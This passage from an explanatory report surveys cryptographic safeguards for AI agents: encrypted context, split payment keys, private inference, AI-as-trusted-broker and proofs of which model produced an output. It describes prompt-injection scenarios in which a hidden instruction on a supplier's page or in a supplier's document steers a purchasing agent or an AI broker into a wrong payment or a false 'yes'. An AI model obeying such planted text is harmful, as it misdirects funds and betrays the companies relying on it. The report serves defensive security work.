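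At Level 3, only someone entitled to see everything in the agent's context can decrypt the result, much as FIDES combines the readers of two files. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. Either figure would tell her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000, so the wrapper encrypts the answer so that she can't read it. The secret-balance trick would also fail here, because the wrapper takes into account everything the agent has read. The rule would hide even harmless averages, so an operator can approve particular tools that release them.

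Karthikeyan and colleagues report 914 scenarios, with correct results in about 84% and no loss of privacy in any. The agents' success varied widely between types of scenario:

| Scenario | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Someone impersonates another user | 74 | 98.6% |
| Two records have similar names | 48 | 51.2% |
| Data must reach the right agent through a chain | 36 | 48.2% |
| Agents schedule or negotiate without revealing context | 34 | 10% |
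| Attacks copied from real data thefts | 12 | 0% |

The 84% figure overstates the agents' accuracy. Of the 914 scenarios, 576 are four sets of 144, one for each kind of ordinary mistake, such as choosing the wrong database, and all four sets appear to contain the same scenarios. In the other 338, the agents were right about 63% of the time.

The perfect privacy score means that nobody decrypted data without the right key. A data owner might still object to some of the results. When users asked for a median, the agent sometimes gave a sum, which Karthikeyan and colleagues count as private because the system permits sums. They also told a "compliance agent" to refuse questions about who ranked highest or lowest, but it let them through.

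The operator sets the level, so a hijacked model can't turn the encryption off. But if the operator chooses Level 1 for salaries, the agents will exchange them in plain text. At Level 3, the wrapper encrypts the model's whole output, so a salary that the model puts in an ordinary sentence does no harm. This protects only data that somebody tagged in advance. The system halts if it finds a tag missing from its data. But a price limit that the owner types into the agent's instructions isn't a database cell, so the guarantee doesn't cover it unless someone tags it too.

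These arrangements may be enough inside one company. They are harder to accept between the manufacturer and the supplier, because the Level 3 agent works on unencrypted data and the central authority could issue itself any key. Both companies would have to trust whoever ran the agent and the authority, and MPC avoids the need for that trust. The first version of the paper left secret sharing between agents to future work. The homomorphic encryption option hides the data from the agent, but sorting about 50 encrypted numbers took around 150 seconds on a small cloud server.

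### Splitting the key to a payment

Threshold signing replaces the purchasing agent's payment login with a signing key that no single machine holds. The holders of the key's shares must cooperate to produce each signature, which the bank checks like any other signature.

Schnorr signatures, a widely used type, show how this works. The key is a secret number, and the bank knows a public value derived from it. Suppose the agent holds the share 30 and a policy service holds 45, so the key is 75. The arithmetic is again modulo 101, though real keys are vastly larger. A payment then goes as follows:

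1. The agent drafts an order for 120 euros to supplier 12 and sends the complete order to the policy service.
2. The service reads the payee and amount from the order and checks them against the company's rules. If the order breaks a rule, the service refuses to take part.
3. Each side picks a fresh random number, here 12 for the agent and 60 for the service. They commit to public values derived from these numbers and then exchange them.
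4. Each side computes a hash of the order, the combined public value and the public key. Here the hash is 10.
5. The agent computes 12 + 10·30 = 312, which is 9 modulo 101. The service computes 60 + 10·45 = 510, which is 5.
6. The agent adds the two results to get 14, which completes the signature.

The full key would have given the same answer, since 72 + 10·75 = 822, which is also 14 modulo 101, but nobody had to assemble the key. The random numbers hide the key shares, so each side must use a new one every time. If the agent reused 12 with a different hash, anyone who saw both of its results could work out its share.

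The policy service must receive the actual payment order. If it accepted only a hash and the agent's claim that the payment was for 120 euros, it could help sign a transfer that empties the account. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, applies its rules to the recipient and amount in the data to be signed and ignores what the caller declares. Its guarantee fails if the agent can call the signing functions directly. A split key removes this danger, because the agent cannot produce a valid signature without the other share.

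Reading the order also has a drawback, because it gives the service a record of whom the company pays and how much. If the service enforces the limit per valve, it needs that limit too. An outside firm that ran the service would learn a good deal about the company's purchasing.

Even a complete order doesn't show what the owner asked for. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) proposes binding the user's exact prompt to the session before the agent reads anything from outside, so that hostile text can't change the record later. The service could then compare the order with the prompt. The comparison is easy enough for "buy 1,000 valves from supplier 12", but for "sort out my travel refund" a person or another model would have to judge whether a payment fits.

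According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), an attacker who takes over the agent's machine may get only one share of the key, which isn't enough to sign. But the attacker can still ask the policy service to co-sign any payment that the rules allow, as the agent would, so a split key can't make up for a loose policy. If the rules permit 200 euros a day to any account, the attacker can take that much every day until somebody notices.

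A compromised policy service also has only one share of the key, so it can't pay anyone by itself. But it can block every payment or approve everything the agent proposes. If it approves everything, the agent has no limits, and a single hidden instruction on a supplier's page could be enough to rob the company. An attacker who controls both machines has the whole key. By comparison, *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call on a separate machine but keeps all the users' keys and secrets there. An attacker who broke into that gateway would get them all without any help from the agent.

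The holders can replace their shares without changing the key. If the agent adds 20 to its share of 30 and the service subtracts 20 from its share of 45, they hold 50 and 25, which still add up to 75. A thief who copied the agent's old share of 30 and later steals the service's new share of 25 gets 55, which is useless. This helps only if the holders replace their shares between the two thefts.

A company might also give a third share to an employee's phone. If any two of the three shares can sign, the employee and the agent can keep paying suppliers while the policy service is down. But they could also bypass the service while it is running. The service can reliably block a payment only if its share is required for every signature, in which case payments stop whenever the service is down.

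### Running the model itself under MPC

Neither of these uses hides the agent's prompt from the owner of the machine that runs the model. To hide it, the client can split the prompt into shares and send them to servers that don't collude, which then evaluate the whole model on the shares.

Multiplying by large tables of weights takes most of the time in an ordinary model, but it is relatively fast on shares. The difficulty comes from the non-linear functions that models repeatedly apply between these multiplications, such as the softmax that turns scores into proportions. These functions require comparisons and divisions, which are slow on shares.

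PUMA, a system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B. It ran on three servers, and its security depended on them following the protocol and not colluding. The time grows with the length of the prompt, because the model relates each token to the ones before it, so an agent that had just read a dozen suppliers' pages would have waited much longer.

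Newer systems prepare comparisons in advance using a technique called function secret sharing. Suppose two servers hold shares of a secret number x and need to know whether it is below 7, with arithmetic modulo 16. During preparation, a dealer picks a random mask, say 12. Adding this mask turns the numbers below 7 into 12, 13, 14, 15, 0, 1 and 2. The dealer hides this range in two keys, one for each server. If x is 5, the servers later open x + 12 = 17, which is 1 modulo 16 and reveals nothing about x. Each server then applies its key to the public value 1 and gets a random-looking bit. The two bits differ exactly when x is below 7. The comparison needs no further messages.

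*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) combines all the comparisons that a non-linear function needs into one batch and fetches the numbers for the next step in a second batch. On BERT and GPT-style models, it ran 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as Sigma, the previous leader among such systems, and sent 9% to 16% less data once the inputs were known. These ratios don't give a time per token for any particular prompt.

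FuseFSS assumes two servers that follow the protocol, at most one of which is corrupt. It also assumes a dealer that prepares material in advance, and every run uses up fresh material. In its standard setting the model's weights are public, which suits an open model but not one that a vendor wants to keep secret.

Overall progress in private transformer inference is hard to measure. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, examined 62 systems. Of the 1,891 possible pairs, only 395 had been tested on the same workload. When Das and colleagues also matched what each system protected, whom it trusted and which overheads it counted, they found only one pair with directly comparable results, and in that case researchers had deliberately reimplemented a system on the same benchmark. Better protocols contributed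 to the gains in 49 of the 62 papers, but every headline speed-up also involved something else, such as faster hardware, a simplified model or a weaker baseline.

The largest model that any of these systems had run under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, while some production models exceed a trillion. Most tests used models about the size of BERT and assumed that the parties follow the protocol. For a model of about 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project minutes to hours per token, with gigabytes of data moved during the run and terabytes for the one-time set-up. Even at one minute per token, a 500-token program like those CaMeL's planning model writes would take more than eight hours. These figures are extrapolated from smaller systems, each with its own assumptions, but they would have to be too high by a very large factor for an agent to work this way.

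*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assessed 50 defences for hosted language models and found that customers could adopt none of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider without its cooperation. MPC also requires a second operator that both sides believe won't collude with the first.

Private inference can also make prompt injection harder to catch. The servers can't read a supplier's page, so they can't scan it for attacks unless they run the scanner under MPC as well.

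### A cloud account that nobody controls alone

*Secure Agents* (Khambhati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this overhead by keeping the heavy computation out of MPC. Its "agent" is a phantom identity that several organisations control together, not a language model. It can send cloud services requests whose contents none of the organisations can see.

The manufacturer and the supplier could use such an identity to rent a machine, load both companies' data and run an ordinary program, perhaps one that uses a language model. The program runs at normal speed because MPC handles only the requests that set up the work. The MPC also protects against parties that break the protocol.

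The companies no longer have to trust each other with the account, but the cloud provider can still read the data during the computation unless its hardware prevents this. A company that already rents its servers from the same provider may not mind, but joint control of the account doesn't protect against a hostile host machine. The method is also a poor fit for a single price comparison, because the requests add a fixed overhead that Khambhati and colleagues expect to spread over a long computation. The two companies would still have to agree on the program and on what it may output, since otherwise it could print the supplier's minimum price.

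### A language model as the trusted broker

Some questions are unsuited to a multi-party computation protocol, however fast it runs. The manufacturer may want to know whether a supplier's confidential test reports satisfy the manufacturer's confidential specification, when both are long documents written by engineers. A human expert trusted by both sides could read them and answer yes or no.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this job to a language model. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. For Yao's millionaires, the inputs would be two whole numbers and the only permitted outputs would be "first" and "second". The model must keep no memory of what it reads, information must flow only along agreed routes that the parties can verify, and the model must be good enough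 at the task.

Shumailov and colleagues concede that this gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, because security depends on how a model behaves in a given environment. They doubt that anyone could fully prove such a system correct, because a request in ordinary language may not define a precise function. In practice, the parties would need an open model so that everyone could check what runs, but an attacker can study such a model at leisure and craft inputs that fool it.

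That last point seems the most serious for the valve purchase. The supplier writes one of the documents and could hide an instruction in it to answer "yes". The limit on outputs would keep the specification from leaking, but the manufacturer would get a wrong answer from a broker it had agreed to trust. Repeated questions would also leak the documents bit by bit, just as repeated offers reveal a price.

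In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (March 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier was sympathetic to the idea but called it "mostly science fiction". He suggested that two people could test a model in their own laboratory as often as they liked before trusting it. Testing would reveal ordinary unfairness, but probably not a weakness that only a specially written document triggers. One reader of his post objected that two people comparing incomes could agree on a trivial program instead. That is true for incomes, but nobody knows how to write such a program for the engineers' documents. Another reader asked how anyone would know that the model had been deleted afterwards.

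Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, point out that the 2025 paper gave no concrete details, and they built part of what it proposed. Their version runs language models in trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor that can report what code they run. The isolated models still revealed confidential inputs in their answers, so Duddu and He trained them to resist repeating secrets word for word and added a monitor that rewrites answers that give a secret away in other words.

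They report negligible leakage, even against attackers who knew the defence, and a loss of less than 6 percentage points on other tasks. In one application, several parties contribute lists of prescribed drugs and learn only which drug classes the lists have in common. In another, the model reads every record in a database for each question, so that the access pattern doesn't reveal which record mattered. This keeps the question private, but the work grows with the size of the database.

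Duddu and He's definition of confidentiality is narrower than MPC's. It requires that the secrets the owners have marked stay out of the answers, while an MPC simulator must account for everything the other parties receive. All parties must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the guarantee excludes attacks that exploit timing and similar signals from the hardware. This may still be an improvement for two companies that would otherwise show the documents to a consultant.

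## Verifiable computing: proving which model produced an output

Two companies that let a language model judge their confidential documents need to know that it is the model they agreed on. Whoever runs the machine could substitute a smaller model, and the companies couldn't tell from a bare "yes". The auditor of the valve purchase needs the same assurance about the order. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Without such proof, a customer can't tell whether outside evaluations of a model still apply to the one they are using.

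The auditor could run the model again, but that takes as much computation as the first run. It also requires the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which many vendors keep secret. Verifiable computing is meant to avoid both problems. Its simplest method checks the multiplication of two matrices (tables of numbers), an operation that takes up most of a language model's running time.

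### Freivalds' check

Suppose a server multiplies the matrices A and B for a client and returns a product C with one wrong entry, 51 instead of 50:

```
A = 1 2    B = 5 6    true AB = 19 22    claimed C = 19 22
    3 4        7 8              43 50                43 51
```

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check C without multiplying A by B. The client picks a random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C·r. If C is right, the two always match. Here there are four possible lists:

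| r | A·(B·r) | C·r | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1,0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0,1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1,1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The list (1,0) misses the error because its zero cancels the second column, where the error is.

Any wrong product fails at least half of these tests. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, some row of D contains an entry d that isn't zero, and the test can miss the error only if that row times r equals zero. Fix every number in r except the one that multiplies d. Switching that number from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so at most one of the two choices gives zero. The client picks a fresh r each time, so after k tests

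> probability of missing the error ≤ (1/2)^k

Twenty tests bring this probability below one in a million. If the client works modulo 101 and picks numbers from 0 to 100, at most one choice in 101 gives zero, so three tests are enough.

Each test needs three multiplications of a matrix by a list. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, that is 75 million multiplications of single numbers, compared with 125 billion to compute the product in the usual way.

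The client must pick r after the server has sent C. A server that knew r would be (1,1) could change the bottom row from 43 and 50 to 42 and 51, and the total would still be 93. The client also needs all of A, B and C, so a customer who isn't allowed to see the weights can't use this check.

### Commitments to a whole model

First, the provider has to fix its weights so that it can't adapt them to each answer. It can do this with a commitment, even for billions of weights. The provider applies a hash function to each block of weights, turning the block into a short value. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. The provider then hashes these values in pairs and repeats the process on the results until a single value remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and its last value, the root, fixes every weight. To reveal one block out of about a million, the provider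 sends the block and 20 other hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root. If the weights are secret, the provider mixes random data into each block before hashing it, so that nobody can test guesses about the weights against the hashes.

Random spot checks on raw weights would almost never find a single changed number, so many proof systems first expand the data with an error-correcting code. The system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) turns each column of weights into a list twice as long, and any half of the list determines the rest. If two columns differ in even one weight, their lists differ in more than half their places. A check at one random place therefore distinguishes them more than half the time, and the system checks at least 153 places.

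### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, published in 1992, lets a prover convince a verifier that a long sum is correct, although the verifier evaluates only one point of the formula behind it. The last entry of the true product above is a short example:

> 3·6 + 4·8 = 50

Number the two terms 0 and 1. The first factors, 3 and 4, lie on the line 3 + k, and the second factors, 6 and 8, lie on the line 6 + 2k. The sum is therefore g(0) + g(1), where

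> g(k) = (3 + k)(6 + 2k) = 18 + 12k + 2k²

With arithmetic modulo 101, the protocol goes like this:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 50 and sends the formula for g.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
3. The verifier picks a random k, say 10, and calculates g(10) = 338, which is 35 modulo 101.
4. The verifier obtains the values of the two original lines at k = 10, which are 13 and 26. Their product is also 338, so the claim passes.

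A prover who claims 51 has to send a different formula, for example 18 + 13k + 2k². This passes step 2, since 18 + 33 = 51, but at k = 10 it gives 348, which is 45 modulo 101 instead of 35. Two different formulas of this kind agree at most at two values of k, so a random k exposes the lie with probability at least 99/101.

A sum of 4,096 terms takes twelve rounds. The parties number the terms in binary, which takes twelve digits, and each round replaces one digit with a random number. At the end, the verifier needs only one value from each matrix. If F is the set of random numbers to choose from, n the number of rounds and d the highest power in the formulas, the chance of accepting a false sum is at most

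> n·d / |F|

With twelve rounds and squares, that is 24/101 in the toy arithmetic, which is far too high. Sable picks from about 2¹²⁴ numbers, which reduces it to about 2⁻¹¹⁹.

A polynomial commitment lets the verifier carry out step 4 without reading the weights. The provider reveals the polynomial's value at one random point and proves that it fits the committed data. To cover every entry of a matrix product at once, the verifier asks about a random combination of its rows and columns, much as Freivalds' r combines the columns, and the parties run sum-check on that one number.

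### Succinct proofs and zero knowledge

In the protocol described so far, the verifier has to be online to send random numbers. The Fiat–Shamir method replaces these with hashes of all the messages up to that point, so the prover can write the whole proof alone and an auditor can check it months later. But a dishonest prover can then try many versions of a lie in private until the hashes let one pass, so the chance of success per attempt has to be tiny. In Sable it is about 2⁻¹⁰³, so the chance that any of 2⁶⁰ attempts succeeds is at most about 2⁻⁴³.

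A proof is succinct if it is much shorter than the computation and much quicker to check. Cryptographers call such proofs SNARKs, short for "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge".

A succinct proof may still leak secrets. Each Sable proof reveals a small part of the encoded weights, and Solberg estimates that a client could reconstruct all of them after about 19,000 proofs. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are public. A zero-knowledge proof prevents such leaks by adding random masks to the values it reveals. As with multi-party computation, the standard is that a simulator without the secret weights could produce messages that look like the real ones.

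### From one product to a whole model

When a language model processes text, it passes numbers through dozens of layers, in what is called a forward pass. Each layer alternates matrix products with other operations, such as the softmax. Sable proves a forward pass roughly as follows:

1. The provider commits to the weights, once for each model.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and commits to the intermediate results.
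3. For each matrix product, sum-check turns a claim about the result into claims about the inputs and the weights.
4. Functions such as exponentials have a fixed table of inputs and outputs, and a "lookup argument" proves that every pair the model used is in the table.
5. The claims lead back layer by layer from the answer to the prompt. The verifier knows both of these and checks the claims about weights against the commitment.

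These steps prove statements about whole numbers, but models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors change the order depending on how many requests they handle together, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Proof systems of this kind therefore replace the model with a version that uses integer arithmetic, in which every rounding follows a fixed rule.

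Proofs for models of useful size are recent. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a run of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model, according to Solberg. (Parameters are, roughly, the individual weights.)

### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype that its Frontier Red Team built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It produces zero-knowledge proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only some of its weights, here about 17 billion, for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these figures:

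| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed on one H100 graphics processor | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to verify | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| One-time commitment to the weights | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| GPU time, compared with an ordinary server | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

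This is a large advance on earlier work. VerInf, another proof system, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Anthropic's technical report, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second for a different model but has not published its code.

FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens per second includes the text the model reads. It handled 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together in 223 seconds, so a customer would wait almost four minutes for a proof. By default, each proof covers only the one token that follows the text, so a batch yields 24 checked tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this mode made no measurable difference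 to the speed.

Anthropic compared proving time with the time that vLLM, a widely used serving program, takes to process the same text as a prompt. Generating a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than processing a prompt, so a provider that proved all its answers would need many more processors, but not necessarily 70 to 95 times as many.

The context limit of 1,024 tokens rules out most agent work. The purchasing agent's prompt contains a dozen suppliers' pages, and the provider can't shorten it for the proof because the answer depends on all of it. FlashProve also works only with mixture-of-experts models and assumes deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token, but most chat services pick among the likely tokens at random. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could reveal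 something about the weights.

Solberg's results for Sable suggest that some of these limits are not fundamental. On one GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a 32-billion-parameter model's computation over 4,096 tokens, and 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens. Its proofs cover the whole reply, including random choices, which are determined by a seed the provider can't pick alone. The tradeoff is that the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and a 4,096-token proof is 135 MiB.

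Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete (honest proofs pass), sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so people have to compare them by hand. No formal proof covers the C++ verifier, which customers would normally use.

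The prover has no formal guarantee either. This matters less for soundness, because a sound verifier rejects false claims from any prover, but a mistake in the prover's random masks could break secrecy by exposing the weights.

The proof also comes after the answer, so a customer may act on a forged reply before learning that it has no valid proof, as Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out. The company could have its payment service wait for the proof, but this would delay each order by minutes. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artefact, and Ticong reports no announced plans to use it in commercial Claude services.

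### The proved model and the served model

An honest provider can also fail the check. Ticong reports that Anthropic's team compared 192 replies that the model had produced with ordinary floating-point arithmetic against the integer version. None matched the integer version's highest-scoring token at every position.

This result is less surprising given how often the two models choose different tokens. According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if the differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match completely. Most differences probably occur where two tokens have almost equal scores, but an exact check still fails at the first difference.

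One solution is to accept tokens that the model scores close to its top choice. This weakens the proof, because a provider could write the reply with a cheaper model and then run the real model over the finished text to create the proof. The reply would pass as long as its tokens stayed within the limits.

Solberg proposes serving the integer model itself, so that customers get the version that the proof describes. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token first as the original did at 86.3% of positions. Two integer versions of newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Providers might object more to the loss of speed than to these differences in output. Solberg's server needed 1.30 seconds to process a 4,096-token prompt, compared with 0.46 seconds for a standard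 server.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove floating-point runs directly. Despite its name, the project is separate from Anthropic's. The provider commits to a permitted rounding error for each operation, and the proof shows that randomly selected steps stay within it. Errors can't build up, because each check starts from the inputs that the server actually used. Song reports no false alarms in almost four million checks of honest computation. However, the default settings would let a provider skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens in every reply. Lowering this threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work for the proof.

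Proving a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 103 times as long as producing it, even with 153 samples in a less secure mode. Song therefore suggests proving at most 1% of replies, chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of them. Song worked alone, and nobody else appears to have checked these results.

### Cheaper checks with other assumptions

Most of the computation in a full proof goes toward convincing a customer who doesn't have the model's weights, trusts nobody and wants to catch even a single false step. Relaxing any of these requirements makes the check require much less computation.

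A client with more information can check the matrix products itself. With Freivalds' method, this takes very little computation when the same weights are used for many requests. Someone with access to the weight matrix W picks a secret random list r and calculates W·r once. When the server later claims that input X gives output Y, the client compares X·(W·r) with Y·r. If W has 5,000 rows and columns and X is a single row, the check takes 10,000 multiplications, while recalculating Y would take 25 million.

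But the client needs the inputs and outputs of every product, and has to calculate the softmax and similar functions itself. After enough requests, it could work out W from these inputs and outputs by ordinary algebra. The check therefore suits an open model on a rented server better than a vendor's secret one.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the server uses a Merkle tree to commit to the record of a whole run, then opens entries along randomly chosen paths through that record. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, this cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds.

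Checking a sample of steps works well when cheating affects much of a run. If a provider used a different model, most steps would be inconsistent with the committed weights, so a few checks would usually detect the switch. If only 1% of steps are false, 100 independent checks miss all of them 37% of the time, and 500 miss them less than 1% of the time. A provider that changes a single step has a good chance of going undetected.

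The samples also have to be unpredictable. Lim and Yong's 2026 system for a 70-billion-parameter model proves 5 of 163 blocks, which takes about 21 minutes. If the choice of blocks came from a hash of the provider's own messages, a cheating provider could change a random value and hash again until the samples missed the false block. Song estimates that this would take 12.5 milliseconds, so the system needs random numbers from an outside source. Song's system uses enough samples to withstand such retries. At the default settings, it takes 105 samples from each of three groups of steps. If half the steps in a group are false, the probability that all 105 samples miss them is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵.

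DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, works with floating-point numbers and needs no cryptographic proof. The verifier reruns the prompt on its own copy of the weights, using the same random seed. Ordinary numerical noise should change a token only when two choices were almost tied, so larger differences suggest that the provider used another model or a lower-precision number format. DiFR can also compare compressed versions of the model's internal values.

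According to Song, DiFR has an AUC above 0.999 at detecting models whose weights have been reduced to 4 bits. If you picked one honest and one altered run at random, DiFR would rate the altered one as more suspicious over 999 times in 1,000. The verifier still has to choose a threshold that balances false alarms against missed cases. DiFR requires the weights and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions from the vendor, so it is useful to an auditor with access to the model or a vendor checking its own servers, but an ordinary customer can't use it.

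| Method | What the verifier needs | Cheating it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | The commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof | Anything outside the checked tokens |
| Client checks the products | Precomputed values and all intermediate results | Errors outside the products, unless the client recalculates those steps |
| Sampled proofs | The commitment and the opened samples | Changes to a small part of the run |
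| DiFR | The weights, the full prompt and the seed | Changes no larger than numerical noise |

Trusted execution environments are another alternative, for customers who trust the hardware's manufacturer.

### What a valid proof establishes

A valid proof shows that the model the provider committed to produces a given output from a given input. The customer has to get the commitment from someone who can vouch that it matches the named model. Otherwise, a provider could commit to a cheap model, label it as an expensive one, and attach a valid proof to every answer.

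Even a model's published size can be misleading. Song describes Hollow-LLM, an attack by Gong, Liu and Li in which a provider fills a large architecture with zeros or other weights that require almost no computation. The customer pays for a large model and gets the results of a small one. The proof cannot reveal this, because the answer did come from the committed weights, but an independent evaluation of the committed model could.

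The input matters just as much, because many vendors add hidden instructions before the customer's text, and these can change the answer. Solberg's design requires the verifier to receive the complete text, including any such instructions, and to reject a proof for any other input. A provider can also cut a reply short. FlashProve accepts such a reply, because the beginning of a genuine answer is also genuine output, whereas Sable checks that the model stopped by itself or reached an agreed length.

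Suppose a future system can handle the purchasing agent's full prompt, and the order for 1,000 valves comes with a valid proof. The auditor then knows that nobody swapped the model or altered its reply. But the proof would still be valid if the model had obeyed a hidden instruction about a new bank account or repeated a supplier's false claim about its valves. A separate proof is needed to show that the order followed the company's payment rules.

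## Proving that an agent's action followed a policy

A payment rule is usually a few comparisons between numbers. Proving that an order obeys such a rule can take milliseconds, whereas proving which model wrote the order takes minutes. Even if the model malfunctions or is hijacked, the agent can't produce a valid proof for a payment that breaks the rule.

### A spending rule with hidden figures

Suppose an outside firm runs the policy service that must help sign the company's payments. Every payment must leave at least 5,000 euros in the account. The company wants the firm to enforce this rule without learning that the balance is 50,000 euros or that the valves cost 40,000.

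The agent can use Pedersen commitments, which hide a number v with a random number r:

> C = v·G + r·H

G and H are public. In this example, G is 3, H is 7, amounts are in thousands of euros, and the arithmetic is modulo 101:

1. The agent commits to the balance with r = 20. This gives 50·3 + 20·7 = 290, which is 88.
2. It commits to the payment with r = 8. This gives 40·3 + 8·7 = 176, which is 75.
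3. The service subtracts the payment and the required minimum: 88 − 75 − 5·3 = −2, which is 99. This is a commitment to the 5 that would remain above the minimum, since 5·3 + 12·7 = 99. The service knows neither the 5 nor the 12.
4. The agent proves that the number hidden in 99 is not negative and that the payment is at least 1.

Like a single secret share, the 88 reveals nothing about the balance. The agent also must not be able to claim later that 88 stood for a different balance. With numbers this small, the agent could easily do that, but real systems use points on an elliptic curve, where finding a second balance that fits is infeasible.

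Step 4 needs a range proof because a shortfall of 1 would appear as 100 modulo 101, not as −1. The agent shows that the hidden number fits in six binary digits, which cover 0 to 63. It commits to each digit, proves that each is 0 or 1, and proves that together they make up the committed number, which it can do for 5 but not for 100. Real systems use a far larger modulus so that large negative numbers also fall outside the range. The payment has to be positive for the same reason as in the purse.

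The bank still has to know how much to pay. The order can contain the commitment 75, and the agent can give the bank the 40 and the 8 used to compute it. The bank then recalculates the commitment and refuses the order if the result isn't 75.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a gateway for proofs of this kind. In his example, a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a $10 million cap without revealing that the order is for $7.35 million. With Bulletproofs, a compact type of range proof, proving took 6.2 milliseconds on one virtual processor, verifying took 1.0 millisecond, and the proof was 608 bytes. These measurements appear to cover a single range proof, but checking the cap requires two, so a complete check probably takes about twice as long.

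The gateway accepts only rules signed by the staff responsible for them. Otherwise a hijacked agent could register a very high cap and then prove that it had complied. Fixed rules also protect the agent's secrets. A checker that could choose its own caps could find the amount by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, as the buyer did to find the supplier's floor.

Many company rules can't be expressed as arithmetic. Gopalakrishna gives the example of a rule that a message must be appropriate for a client. The proofs also don't hide when checks happen or how many there are, so a burst of checks could reveal that a client is trading heavily.

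Earlier performance figures for this approach are much less informative. In *The Aegis Protocol*, Adapala and Alugubelly (2025) report a median of 2.79 seconds per proof and no successes in 20,000 attacks. Both results come from a simulation of up to 1,000 agents. The simulation drew each proof's duration from a distribution they had calibrated to a median of about 2.79 seconds, and the simulated attackers never changed their strategy. Their example policy allows an agent to log data only if its clearance is at least as high as the data's classification. They describe both levels as public, so anyone could compare them without a proof.

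### One proof for one request

The proof that the agent followed the spending rule isn't yet tied to a particular order. A thief could copy it and attach it to a second order for the same amount, or reuse it a week later, when the account is nearly empty.

To prevent this, Gopalakrishna's gateway first issues a nonce, a number used only once. The prover uses hashes in place of the verifier's random numbers, and the input to those hashes includes the nonce, the order's reference, the rule's version and both agents' identities. If any of these changes, the hashes change and the proof fails.

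Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, set out the full condition for accepting a request. With n as the nonce, t as the request's time and N as the set of nonces already used, the gateway accepts only if

> the proof is valid, n ∉ N, and t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max

Cryptography alone can't enforce the middle condition, because a copied proof is identical to the original. The gateway must record which nonces it has accepted, and two gateways that don't share this record could each accept the same proof once. The proof must also include n and t, or a thief could combine an old proof with a new nonce.

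Their prototype took about 352 milliseconds to create an 805-byte proof and 309 milliseconds to check it. These times include starting the software from the command line, so they aren't directly comparable with Gopalakrishna's. The prototype binds a proof to a hash of the agent's plan, but not to the policy's version or the circumstances of the request. It also requires a trusted setup, and nobody has independently audited its circuit, the set of equations that the proof covers.

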